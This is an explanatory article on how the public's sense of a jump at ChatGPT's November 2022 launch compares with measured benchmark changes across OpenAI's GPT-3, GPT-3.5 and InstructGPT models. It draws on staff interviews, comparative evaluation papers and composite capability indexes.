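# Perceived jumps in AI capability and measured benchmark change since ChatGPT

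## What existed before ChatGPT, and what its makers expected

ChatGPT is a conversational AI system that the American company OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022. A user types a question or request into a web page, and a large language model (a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next) writes the reply. Many people saw the launch as a sudden leap in what computers could do, although OpenAI had been selling developers access to models of about the same measured ability since the spring of 2022. Few people outside a small circle had noticed those earlier models. Since the launch, some later models have scored far higher than their predecessors on standard tests but drawn little reaction from most people.

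Explaining either case requires distinguishing perceived jumps from measured changes. A *perceived jump* is a sudden change in what people believe AI can do, and it shows up in usage, surveys, forecasts, markets or commentary. A *measured change* is the difference between two models' scores on the same benchmark. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand exam questions with known answers, that researchers use to compare models.

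### Base models, tuning and prompts

A language model begins as a *base model*, which is trained only to predict text and continues whatever it receives. Given the line "Write a letter to my landlord about the broken boiler", it may produce the letter, but it may also produce four more similar requests, because its training text includes lists of requests too. Base models are not trained to follow instructions, according to *davinci-002*, OpenAI's reference page for one of them.

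People who worked with base models learned ways around this. In *few-shot* prompting, the user puts worked examples into the prompt, such as three questions with their answers, and then adds a fourth question without one, so that the model answers it by continuing the pattern. *Zero-shot* prompting gives the question with no examples. A researcher running a benchmark can prepare a careful few-shot prompt once and use it for every question, but a newcomer at a web page just asks, which is when a base model performs worst.

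*Instruction tuning* is further training that makes a model carry out a request instead of continuing the text. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rank higher. OpenAI's launch post (2022) describes how the company did this for ChatGPT. Human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with data from its earlier InstructGPT project, converted to dialogue, and fine-tuned a model on the mixture. Trainers then held conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI picked some of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternative replies for each, and had trainers rank them. It used the rankings to train a second model, called the reward model, to score replies by how much people would like them. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization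 then adjusted the chatbot so that its replies scored higher. OpenAI repeated this process several times, and no step in the procedure aimed to raise exam scores.

### The release record

GPT-3 came out in 2020 with an application programming interface (API), a service that lets other companies' software send text to a model and get text back. OpenAI at first kept a waiting list, but removed it on 18 November 2021, when it counted tens of thousands of developers on the platform (OpenAI, 2021). Anyone in a supported country could then sign up. The same announcement mentions a series of "Instruct" models, which followed requests better than plain GPT-3, and the Playground, a web page for trying out prompts. People outside OpenAI could therefore type requests to an instruction-following model in a browser a full year before ChatGPT.

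InstructGPT followed in January 2022. That spring, OpenAI put two stronger models on the API: code-davinci-002, a base model trained on text and program code, and text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model built from it. Both belong to the series OpenAI later named GPT-3.5. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) reported that OpenAI announced text-davinci-003 on Monday 28 November. This model was trained using RLHF, whereas text-davinci-002 had learned from human-written demonstrations and from model samples that scored well. ChatGPT came out two days later, and GPT-4 in March 2023.

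| Release | Date | Underlying model | Follows instructions | New dialogue data | Chat page | Free to the general public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and its API | 2020 | GPT-3 | No | No | No | No |
| Instruct series | By November 2021 | GPT-3 | Yes | No | No (Playground only) | No |
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | GPT-3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| code-davinci-002 | Spring 2022 | GPT-3.5 | No | No | No | No |
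| text-davinci-002 | Spring 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Yes | No | No | No |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Yes, with RLHF | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Yes, with RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | GPT-4 | Yes, with RLHF | Yes | Yes | No |

The last three columns all turn to "yes" on one day. Model ability and instruction following had reached developers earlier, and separately.

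The "Underlying model" column needs a qualification, because OpenAI did not announce GPT-3.5 when it released the first models in that family. The name became public only around the time of ChatGPT. AIwire's *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022), published the week after launch, described GPT-3.5 as a previously unannounced update. For about half a year, developers using text-davinci-002 therefore had reason to think they were using another version of GPT-3. Someone whose idea of the state of the art dated from 2020 first encountered both the improved underlying model and the tuning in ChatGPT. "Only the interface was new" is a fair summary for developers who had kept up through 2022, but it leaves out two years of progress for everyone else.

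### How the makers described the difference

The best-known testimony comes from four OpenAI employees who spoke to MIT Technology Review three months after the launch, for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023). John Schulman, a co-founder, said that the models' raw capabilities "as assessed by standard benchmarks, don't actually differ substantially", but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team (which worked on making AI do what its users want), said that it was not a fundamentally more capable model and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, said that ChatGPT came from the same language model as InstructGPT and was made by a similar method, with some conversational data added and the training adjusted a little. He also said that the conversational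 data had "a big positive impact", which retellings often omit.

Andrew Mayne, who was in a pre-launch meeting about the "low-key research preview", remembers the same reasoning. In the OpenAI Podcast episode *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), Mayne, the host, recalled that GPT-3.5 had been out for months and looked like "the same thing" on the evaluations. The new parts were an interface and less need for careful prompting.

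Schulman said in the 2023 interview that the tuning made ChatGPT more readily infer what the user intends, and that users can get where they want by going back and forth. OpenAI's launch post gives an example in which both models were asked about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT went along with the premise and described a very excited visitor, while ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. OpenAI chose the example to flatter the new system, so it shows the kind of difference but not how often it appeared. Both models might well have answered correctly if a test of historical knowledge had asked when Columbus died.

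Schulman later gave a slightly different account in an interview with Manke for the University of California, Berkeley. Schulman again attributed ChatGPT's success to its being easier to use than earlier models "of similar quality", but also said it was "maybe slightly above threshold" in making less up. Users then taught one another by showing off what they had got it to do. By mentioning a threshold, Schulman conceded that some ability had improved slightly and that this small improvement may have mattered a lot.

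These statements need some checking against the calendar. Leike's "almost a year" is generous. GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022 and reached the API in the spring, which leaves six to nine months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar claim in January 2023, in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023): the model for ChatGPT had been in the API for ten months or so. Ten months before the launch takes one back to January 2022 and InstructGPT, which at that point still ran on GPT-3. (Heaven's article describes the January release as a version of GPT-3.5. AIwire had it as a tuned GPT-3, and that fits the model names better. The confusion is easy to fall into, since OpenAI used the InstructGPT label for text-davinci-002 as well.)

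Altman's phrase "the model" is a bigger problem, because ChatGPT's own chat-tuned model was not in the API before the launch. Developers first got it on 1 March 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* announced its release as gpt-3.5-turbo. In 2022 they had the same underlying model with different tuning. If Fedus is right about the conversational data, the difference in tuning matters, and Altman's account omits it.

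The OpenAI staff who described ChatGPT as much the same as earlier models had reasons to play it down, even though companies usually boast about a hit product. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that the team did not see the model as a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already public and they knew it to be safe enough. Heaven reports that OpenAI therefore prepared for this release much as it had for earlier ones, although Leike mentioned extra attempts by staff and outsiders to break the model. That decision would have been harder to defend if ChatGPT had been a fundamental advance. Leike and Schulman also had a professional interest, because they ran the alignment and reinforcement learning teams and were crediting the success to their own line of work.

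Two pieces of evidence avoid most or all of these doubts. OpenAI wrote the launch post before it could know how the public would respond, and the post called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT and dated its underlying model to early 2022. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* quoted Leike as saying that text-davinci-003 scored higher on human preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable". Leike said nearly the same of ChatGPT the following March, but text-davinci-003 came out two days before ChatGPT and never went viral. OpenAI therefore did not make up this view afterwards to explain ChatGPT's unexpected popularity.

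Schulman, however, was comparing ChatGPT only with its close relatives. Nobody in the interview said that ChatGPT scored no better than the GPT-3 of 2020. That is a separate claim, which benchmark results can settle.

### What the staff expected

Expectations inside OpenAI were low. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told staff the day before the launch to expect no more than "one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023), citing The New York Times. Willison (2025), a programmer who keeps a running log of AI news, quotes Brockman in a Forbes article as saying "None of us were that enamored by it". According to the article, Altman and colleagues shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on assistants for particular fields. They returned to it in November, after the alternatives failed to catch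 on among staff and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had excited the industry.

techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024) reports that most employees who answered a poll on OpenAI's internal chat guessed that ChatGPT would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users. When somebody suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic. Willison reproduces a passage from The Atlantic about a betting pool on the first week's users, in which the highest guess was 100,000. The two accounts may describe different pools, or the suggestion of a million may not have been a bet. Either way, most guesses were too low by a factor of ten or more, as ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. Some employees, including people in safety roles, did not know that it had launched.

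Early testers gave little sign that ChatGPT would be popular. Schulman told Manke that 30 or 40 friends and relatives of staff tried the chatbot and liked it, but "no one really raved about it". Brockman recalled in Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI had to pay its testers, who numbered some 200. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI execs shocked by ChatGPT's popularity*, drawing on a Fortune interview with Brockman, adds that testers did not know what to ask. Fedus, by contrast, told Heaven that the private beta gave the team confidence that people might really enjoy the chatbot, but he still thought the odds of success were poor, given how many general-purpose chatbots others had already tried to make.

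The night before ChatGPT launched, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions. A guest on the OpenAI podcast recalled that perhaps five of the answers were acceptable, and that the company then had to decide whether to release the model at all. This informal test was a very poor predictor of what happened the next day.

The staff's gloom isn't good evidence that ChatGPT was nothing new, because they were comparing it with GPT-4, which had finished training in August and which the public had never seen. Brockman said that once a new model arrives inside the company, "all we see is just flaws in the previous one", and he counted the appeal of GPT-3.5 as a "prediction error" of his own. Schulman also said nobody was excited about ChatGPT because a much smarter model already existed. A typical new user was comparing the same system with a customer-service bot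 or a search engine, and benchmark scores don't capture that difference.

### Hindsight in the later accounts

The accounts changed over the years, and Altman's changed most. In January 2023, asked why ChatGPT had surprised people so much, he said "I genuinely don't know". By 2025 he was describing a plan. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he recalls thinking that GPT-4 and a chat interface arriving together would feel to newcomers like a machine passing the Turing test (Alan Turing's proposal that a machine counts as intelligent if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's). He says OpenAI therefore released the interface first, with the weaker model. He also remembers expecting it to do well, though not as well as it did, when many colleagues thought it would flop.

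Some of this may be true. Altman did push the release through, and the others agree that GPT-4 was already waiting to be released. But the confident version fits badly with a story from the podcast, in which Altman told the company's Christmas party, several weeks after launch, that the excitement would die down. Brockman says OpenAI wanted to test its servers before GPT-4 went public, and the launch post says it wanted users' feedback. OpenAI may have had several motives, but the documents from the time deserve more weight than later memories, and their claims are modest. Altman's announcement, as Willison quotes it, called ChatGPT "an early demo of what's possible" with a lot of limitations. The launch post listed them, starting with answers that sound plausible but are wrong.

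Altman later told Stratechery that OpenAI had talked about building a chatbot even before the API existed, but held off because "we just didn't think the model was good enough". If so, the chat interface could have its effect only because the better underlying model of 2022 had arrived some months before.

### Why nobody else built it first

Altman was baffled in January 2023 partly because developers had not built a chat product themselves, even though OpenAI already sold access to what they needed. OpenAI believed that people would want to talk to these models in dialogue and kept telling developers so, and Altman had assumed that somebody would build a product for it. According to the 2025 account, there were even visible signs of demand, as developers were chatting with the models in the Playground just because they found it interesting. The only real line of business on the GPT-3 API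 was copywriting.

Irritated critics reply that OpenAI's rules for the API had long disallowed most of the interesting uses of chatbots. Those guidelines are no longer online, and the charge rests on developers' reports and people's memory of the text. OpenAI's announcement of November 2021 is consistent with it. In that post the company says that it can review applications before they go live, bans adult and political content, and expects to allow "even more use cases over time", which implies that it was still refusing some. An open-ended chatbot is hard to get through such a review because its maker cannot say in advance what users will talk about.

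The rules were probably not the only obstacle. A developer in the summer of 2022 would have been working with text-davinci-002, without the dialogue data that Fedus thought so valuable. Cost was another obstacle. Willison noted in *OpenAI* that the chat-tuned model, when it reached the API, cost a tenth as much as text-davinci-003. OpenAI said it had cut the cost of running ChatGPT by 90 per cent since December. A start-up offering a free public chat page in 2022 would have paid the old price for every word, with no income to cover it. OpenAI could absorb that cost to get feedback, and it didn't need anyone's permission to launch.

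## What benchmarks recorded around November 2022

Outsiders could not easily check John Schulman's claim that ChatGPT scored much like closely related models. Running a benchmark means sending a model hundreds or thousands of questions by program, and at first ChatGPT had only a web page. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023), an analysis written within a month of the launch, reports that comparisons therefore still relied on users' shared experience rather than statistics. Researchers had to wait for gpt-3.5-turbo in March 2023, so systematic scores for "ChatGPT" mostly come from that model or later ones rather than the launch version.

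### Six models on the same language tasks

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) published the first broad comparison, *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, that same month. The team, based mainly at Fudan University, tested six OpenAI models on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task. Two were from the GPT-3 generation, the base model davinci and its instruction-tuned version, text-davinci-001. The other four were code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. For each dataset, the researchers picked the three prompts that worked best and tried them with and without worked examples.

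From each release to the next, scores stayed level on most tasks and fell on a few. Text-davinci-003 did worse than text-davinci-002 on two tasks: judging whether a review is favourable, and judging whether two sentences mean the same. (The second result is uncertain, because the paper also ranks text-davinci-003 first at matching sentences when the prompt has no examples.) Gpt-3.5-turbo did worse than text-davinci-003 on three tasks. Ye and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had made gpt-3.5-turbo smaller.

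The SemEval Laptop dataset shows the pattern well. It tests how well a model can tell from a laptop review whether the writer likes a particular feature, such as the battery. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Released | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 generation | 85.2 | 83.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | Spring 2022 | 92.9 | 97.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | Spring 2022 | 86.4 | 85.4 |
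| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | 83.8 | 85.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 1 March 2023 | 85.6 | 90.8 |

The scores in the "no examples" column show no jump at ChatGPT's launch. Text-davinci-003 got about nine fewer test items right than text-davinci-002, out of 331, a difference that could be due to chance. The best score belongs to code-davinci-002, a base model that almost nobody outside software development had heard of.

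That top score calls for some caution. To save effort or money, Ye and colleagues tested davinci and code-davinci-002 on only 100 items per dataset and text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on up to 1,000, but they tested the two newest models on every item. With 100 items, chance alone can easily shift a score by five points. The tasks, such as labelling parts of speech and picking out names, were also standard in language research before chatbots, and few people used ChatGPT for them.

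The scoring rules could also lower a chatbot's score. SQuAD, a reading test, has a measure called exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is the same as the reference phrase. If the reference is "1506", the reply "Columbus died in 1506" scores zero. Without examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 scored 65 per cent on this measure, text-davinci-003 43 and gpt-3.5-turbo 28. With three examples showing that answers should be short, the same models scored 77, 78 and 64. Most of the apparent drop therefore came from the chat model replying in full sentences, which a person asking a question would probably prefer.

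The newer models were no more robust to altered test items than text-davinci-002, just as they were no more accurate on ordinary questions. Ye and colleagues tested this with software that rewrote laptop reviews to reverse the opinion of the feature. Scores fell from 86 to 57 per cent for text-davinci-002, from 84 to 47 for text-davinci-003, and from 86 to 50 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

### Where the large gain fell

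A second comparison, later in 2023, used harder and more familiar tests. In *GPT-Fathom*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran OpenAI's old models through more than 20 benchmarks under matching conditions, shortly before the company retired the models. Five of the benchmarks appear below. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, ARC-Challenge has school science questions, RACE-high has reading tests for high-school pupils, and GSM8K has grade-school mathematics problems. HumanEval requires models to write short Python programs that pass hidden tests. The last row is a plain average of all 23 scores in the suite other than the one for toxic language.

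| Benchmark | GPT-3 (davinci) | text-davinci-001 | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.3 | 46.7 | 69.1 | 62.1 | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 35.9 | 53.2 | 81.7 | 75.7 | 79.5 | 82.9 |
| RACE-high | 35.0 | 44.3 | 82.3 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K | 12.1 | 15.6 | 60.2 | 47.3 | 59.4 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval | 0.0 | 0.6 | 24.2 | 29.3 | 57.6 | 53.9 |
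| Average of 23 | 25.2 | 33.3 | 53.8 | 53.1 | 58.0 | 61.7 |

The big gain in the table is between text-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002. GPT-3 scored little better on MMLU than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Code-davinci-002, released months before ChatGPT, answered more than two thirds of the questions correctly, and no OpenAI model in the table beat it over the following year.

Some of this step could be an artefact of the method. Zheng and colleagues let each model write its answer freely and then used a program to extract it, so a model that knew the answer but ignored the required format could score zero. Base models are prone to this. Ye and colleagues found that plain GPT-3 often gave no usable answer unless the prompt ended with the word "Answer". The effect can be large. On the DROP reading test, code-davinci-002 scored 11, while text-davinci-002, which OpenAI made from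 it, scored 48.

Comparing text-davinci-001 with text-davinci-002 avoids most of this problem. OpenAI tuned both by the same method, but built the first on GPT-3 and the second on code-davinci-002. The average score rises by about 20 points from the first to the second, by 5 more with text-davinci-003, and by another 4 with gpt-3.5-turbo. On 18 of the 23 scores, the change of base model raised the score more than all of OpenAI's later changes to the series until March 2023 combined.

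It is less clear why the new base model was so much better. Zheng and colleagues point to the program code in its training data, and *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* suggests that the code may also explain the model's step-by-step reasoning. But code-davinci-002 also learned from more recent text and could take in longer passages than GPT-3, and OpenAI did not publish how it trained the model. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* also argues that all the abilities people admired in ChatGPT were already present in code-davinci-002, and that tuning merely brought them out. Its main reason is that the tuning data was tiny compared with the original training data. This makes the claim plausible, and the scores mostly fit it, but neither proves it.

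### Scores that did jump near the launch

Some scores did rise in November, however, most clearly on HumanEval, where text-davinci-003 solved 58 per cent of problems at the first attempt, compared with 29 per cent for text-davinci-002.

Zheng and colleagues tested this by letting the models try each problem many times and counting it as solved if any attempt passed. With 100 attempts, text-davinci-002 solved 89.0 per cent of the problems, text-davinci-003 solved 89.6 and code-davinci-002, the untuned base model, solved 91.5. So the tuning hardly changed which problems the model could solve at all, but it nearly doubled the chance that the first answer worked. GPT-3.5-turbo solved 54 per cent at the first attempt but only 79 per cent in 100 attempts, which fits the suspicion that it was a smaller model.

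This complicates the claim that raw capability stayed the same. A person who types one request and reads one reply would see a model that fails far less often, and would be right to call it better, even though a researcher with 100 attempts and an automatic checker would see no progress. This improvement can't explain the public reaction on its own, because text-davinci-003 had it too and caused no comparable excitement.

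Mathematics is the other exception, with the chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, making large gains over text-davinci-003. It scored 78 per cent against 59 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, 54 against 34 on a version of GSM8K in ten other languages, and 33 against 16 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

It is unclear whether these changes came with the November chat model, because OpenAI kept changing the models it sold under the same name. Between the March and June 2023 versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, the HumanEval score rose from 54 to 80 and the MATH score fell from 33 to 20. Since scores could change that much in three months, nobody can infer the launch version's scores from those of its successor in March. Scores could also differ between the ChatGPT website and the API. In September 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested the free website and found it about level with the June API model on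 grade-school mathematics, but 5 points lower on MMLU and 10 points lower on HumanEval.

The size of the GSM8K gain also depends on the prompt. The scores above come from prompts with worked examples that show each step of the reasoning. When the examples gave only final answers, code-davinci-002 dropped from 60 per cent to 18, text-davinci-003 from 59 to 16 and gpt-3.5-turbo from 78 to 39. The 42-point drop for code-davinci-002 is more than twice the 19-point gain from text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo when the examples included the reasoning.

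Scores on a few older language tasks also changed, but not all in the same direction. On one test of picking out names in text, Ye and colleagues recorded scores of 2 for text-davinci-002, 7 for text-davinci-003 and 14 for gpt-3.5-turbo. On another, the same models scored 55, 50 and 43. Someone could therefore cite the first test to argue that the models improved, or the second to argue that they got worse.

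### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The plain average in the table above gives every percentage point equal weight, even though some points are harder to gain than others. Going from 95 to 97 per cent on an easy test may take as much improvement as going from 40 to 50 per cent on a harder one. An average also works only if every model has taken every test. A *composite index* deals with both problems by fitting a single capability scale to scores from many benchmarks.

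Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is named after Epoch AI, the research organisation where three of the five work. (The other two are at Google DeepMind.) They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope, α, sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. Its curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, and the score is 50 per cent when capability equals difficulty.

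Suppose a new model raises capability from 1.2 to 1.3, and take three benchmarks that all have a slope of 3:

| Difficulty D | Score at C = 1.2 | Score at C = 1.3 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (easy) | 97.3% | 98.0% | 0.7 |
| 1.3 (well matched) | 42.6% | 50.0% | 7.4 |
| 2.5 (hard) | 2.0% | 2.7% | 0.7 |

The improvement is the same in each row, but only the middle benchmark shows it clearly. GPT-4 is a real example. In Epoch AI's published data, it solves 92 per cent of GSM8K but about 1 per cent of a mock competition exam, so neither test would be much use for measuring a slightly better model.

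C, D and α are not known in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together by finding the values that made the formula best match 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models link those benchmarks. Frontier capability has grown by about 0.55 units a year since 2023, so the step of 0.1 in the example corresponds to roughly two months of progress.

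### GPT-3.5 on the long-run trends

The public version of the index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI extended it back to December 2021 to analyze long-run trends. GPT-3.5, dated 15 March 2022, scores 118.6 in the extended version. InstructGPT, dated seven weeks earlier, scores 104.6, and GPT-4, dated a year after GPT-3.5, scores 125.8.

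The step from InstructGPT to GPT-3.5 is 14 points, or roughly 20 months of progress at that period's rate of about 8 points a year in the record score. No model in the table then beat GPT-3.5 until GPT-4, a year later. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that year. However, the table has no entry for text-davinci-003 or for ChatGPT as launched, so it would not show a small rise in November. A GPT-3.5 Turbo from November 2023 is listed at 117.2, which at least shows no sign that a year of chat tuning had raised the score.

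Epoch AI also estimated when progress sped up. The best fit was April 2024, with a plausible range from March 2023 to August 2024, which excludes the month of ChatGPT's launch. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise links the speed-up to the reasoning models that arrived in 2024. This is weak evidence about November 2022, though, because GPT-3.5 is the only point before 2023 in the 2026 report's index data, and a change in trend is hard to detect next to the first data point.

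METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In the METR figures that Epoch AI reproduces, the time horizon is 9 seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and a little over 5 minutes for GPT-4. It grew fourfold from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and ninefold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

GPT-3.5 is not above METR's trend. Before 2024 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, according to the METR study that Ho and colleagues cite. At that rate, the time horizon would have grown from GPT-3's 9 seconds in May 2020 to about 75 seconds in March 2022, twice that of GPT-3.5. The estimates are rough, and the one for GPT-3.5 comes from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a variant released only in September 2023. Newer measurements don't improve these estimates. When METR (2026) moved to a larger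 set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because GPT-3 and others of its age would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

### How much weight the index can bear

The most obvious weakness of the evidence for 2022 is that the data are sparse. Ho and colleagues normally exclude models from before 2023 because only a few have enough scores. When they include those models, the estimated pace of progress falls from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. In Epoch AI's extended index, the uncertainty range is 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 and 80 to 112 for InstructGPT. These ranges overlap, so the actual step could be much smaller or larger than 14 points.

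A deeper objection is that capability has no natural unit. Ho and colleagues had to set the zero point and unit size arbitrarily, using the WinoGrande benchmark, and they concede that a capability of 3 means little by itself. The logistic curve is also an assumption. When they tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent instead, it fitted the scores just as well. Different curves stretch different parts of the scale, so we can't tell for certain from the data whether one gap is twice as large as another. The order of the models, such as GPT-3.5 ranking above InstructGPT, is much more reliable than a figure like "20 months' worth of progress", which depends on the scale.

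The index also leaves out much of what set ChatGPT apart. When a model had several results under different test conditions, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. That is a sensible way to measure a model's best performance, but it removes the difference between a model that needs a carefully built prompt and one that answers a plain question. The index also excludes price and speed, as they note, although both shape people's impressions of a model.

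Companies may also inflate their scores by training towards popular tests, or by publishing only the flattering results. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing two groups of benchmarks. They counted nine as "optimized-for" because at least one leading AI company had publicly reported a score on each, while no leading company had reported scores on the other ten. They then estimated every model's capability separately from each group. If companies were inflating their scores, models should look more capable on the optimized-for benchmarks.

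They did, by 0.12 units on average, or about two and a half months of progress. To test whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers shuffled the benchmarks into random groups and repeated the comparison 100 times for each benchmark used to anchor the scale. Gaps as large as the real one were fairly common, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37, so the result is not statistically significant. But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. Reporting a benchmark score is also weak evidence of having trained for that benchmark.

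More importantly for ChatGPT, the test used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, so it can't rule out contamination in the 2022 scores. GPT-3 was trained on web pages collected up to 2019, while code-davinci-002's training text ran into 2021, according to *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?*. MMLU came out in September 2020, so its questions and answers could have been in the newer model's training text but not in the older one's, which would exaggerate the gain of spring 2022. Contamination is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though. RACE dates from 2017 and ARC from 2018, early enough to have been in GPT-3's training text as well, and code-davinci-002 still beat text-davinci-001 by 38 points on the harder part of RACE and by 28 on the harder part of ARC.

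## Experiments in which instruction tuning changed preferences more than scores

Benchmarks and composite indexes measure how well a model does on prompts prepared by researchers, so how much people like its answers to ordinary requests has to be measured separately. OpenAI measured both on the same models before releasing InstructGPT in January 2022. People preferred a small tuned model to GPT-3, although it scored far below GPT-3 on standard tests.

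### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started from three sizes of GPT-3, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. Most of the prompts were ones that OpenAI's customers had typed into the Playground.

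The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers fitted the reward model's scores, r, to these comparisons so that

probability that a person prefers A to B = σ(r_A − r_B)

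where σ is the same logistic function as in the Epoch index. If A's reward is one unit higher than B's, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is 73 per cent.

The last stage was reinforcement learning against the reward model, as OpenAI later did for ChatGPT. This training can drift towards odd answers that get a high reward but that nobody likes. The researchers therefore reduced the reward when the model's output moved away from that of the version trained on demonstrations. In the final recipe they also continued training the model on some of GPT-3's original text. Tuning the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself.

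### Preferences and scores on the same models

In the main test, the contractors compared answers to prompts from customers who had supplied no training data. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. Because GPT-3 needs careful prompting, the researchers also tested it with a few-shot prompt designed to make it follow instructions, chosen after two of them had each spent an hour competing to find the best one. The contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with or without that prompt.

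The contractors also found less invented content in InstructGPT's answers than in GPT-3's. In tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, the share of answers with invented content was 21 per cent for InstructGPT and 41 per cent for GPT-3.

The benchmark scores looked quite different. SQuAD 2.0 and DROP are reading tests, HellaSwag requires choosing the most sensible continuation of a short description, and the last row shows how closely a translation matches a reference. Each model's prompt began with worked examples.

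| Benchmark | GPT-3, 175 billion | Tuned without original text, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.9 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 27.7 |

GPT-3 leads the small InstructGPT by 11 to 23 points in every row of the table, but the contractors preferred the small model's answers.

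The second column of scores shows what Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax", a loss of performance on some tasks that results from training a model to do what people want. Reinforcement learning on its own lowered GPT-3's scores by about 18 points on SQuAD and 13 on translation. Mixing in the original training text recovered all of the loss on SQuAD and most of it on the other tests, and raised the HellaSwag score above its starting point. The contractors' preferences hardly changed between the two training methods, although the resulting models differed by about 18 points on SQuAD.

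Part of the loss in benchmark scores may come from the form of the answers. Without worked examples, the version trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8 on DROP, far below GPT-3's 27.5. With examples it scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3, so it could evidently still read the passages. DROP's scoring favors short answers, so full-sentence replies probably lowered its score, as they did for gpt-3.5-turbo on SQuAD. The decline in translation is harder to explain this way, because it remained when the models had examples to copy.

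OpenAI's Jan Leike told Fortune (2022) that reviewers and test customers much preferred InstructGPT, although it did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some academic benchmarks.

### What customers typed

Benchmarks could miss the improvement partly because they contained few of the tasks that people wanted done. When the contractors sorted customers' prompts by purpose, about 46 per cent were requests to generate text, 12 per cent were open questions, 11 per cent were brainstorming and 8 per cent were chat. Classification, such as deciding whether a review is favourable, accounted for 3.5 per cent, and closed questions, which come with a passage containing the answer, for 2.6 per cent.

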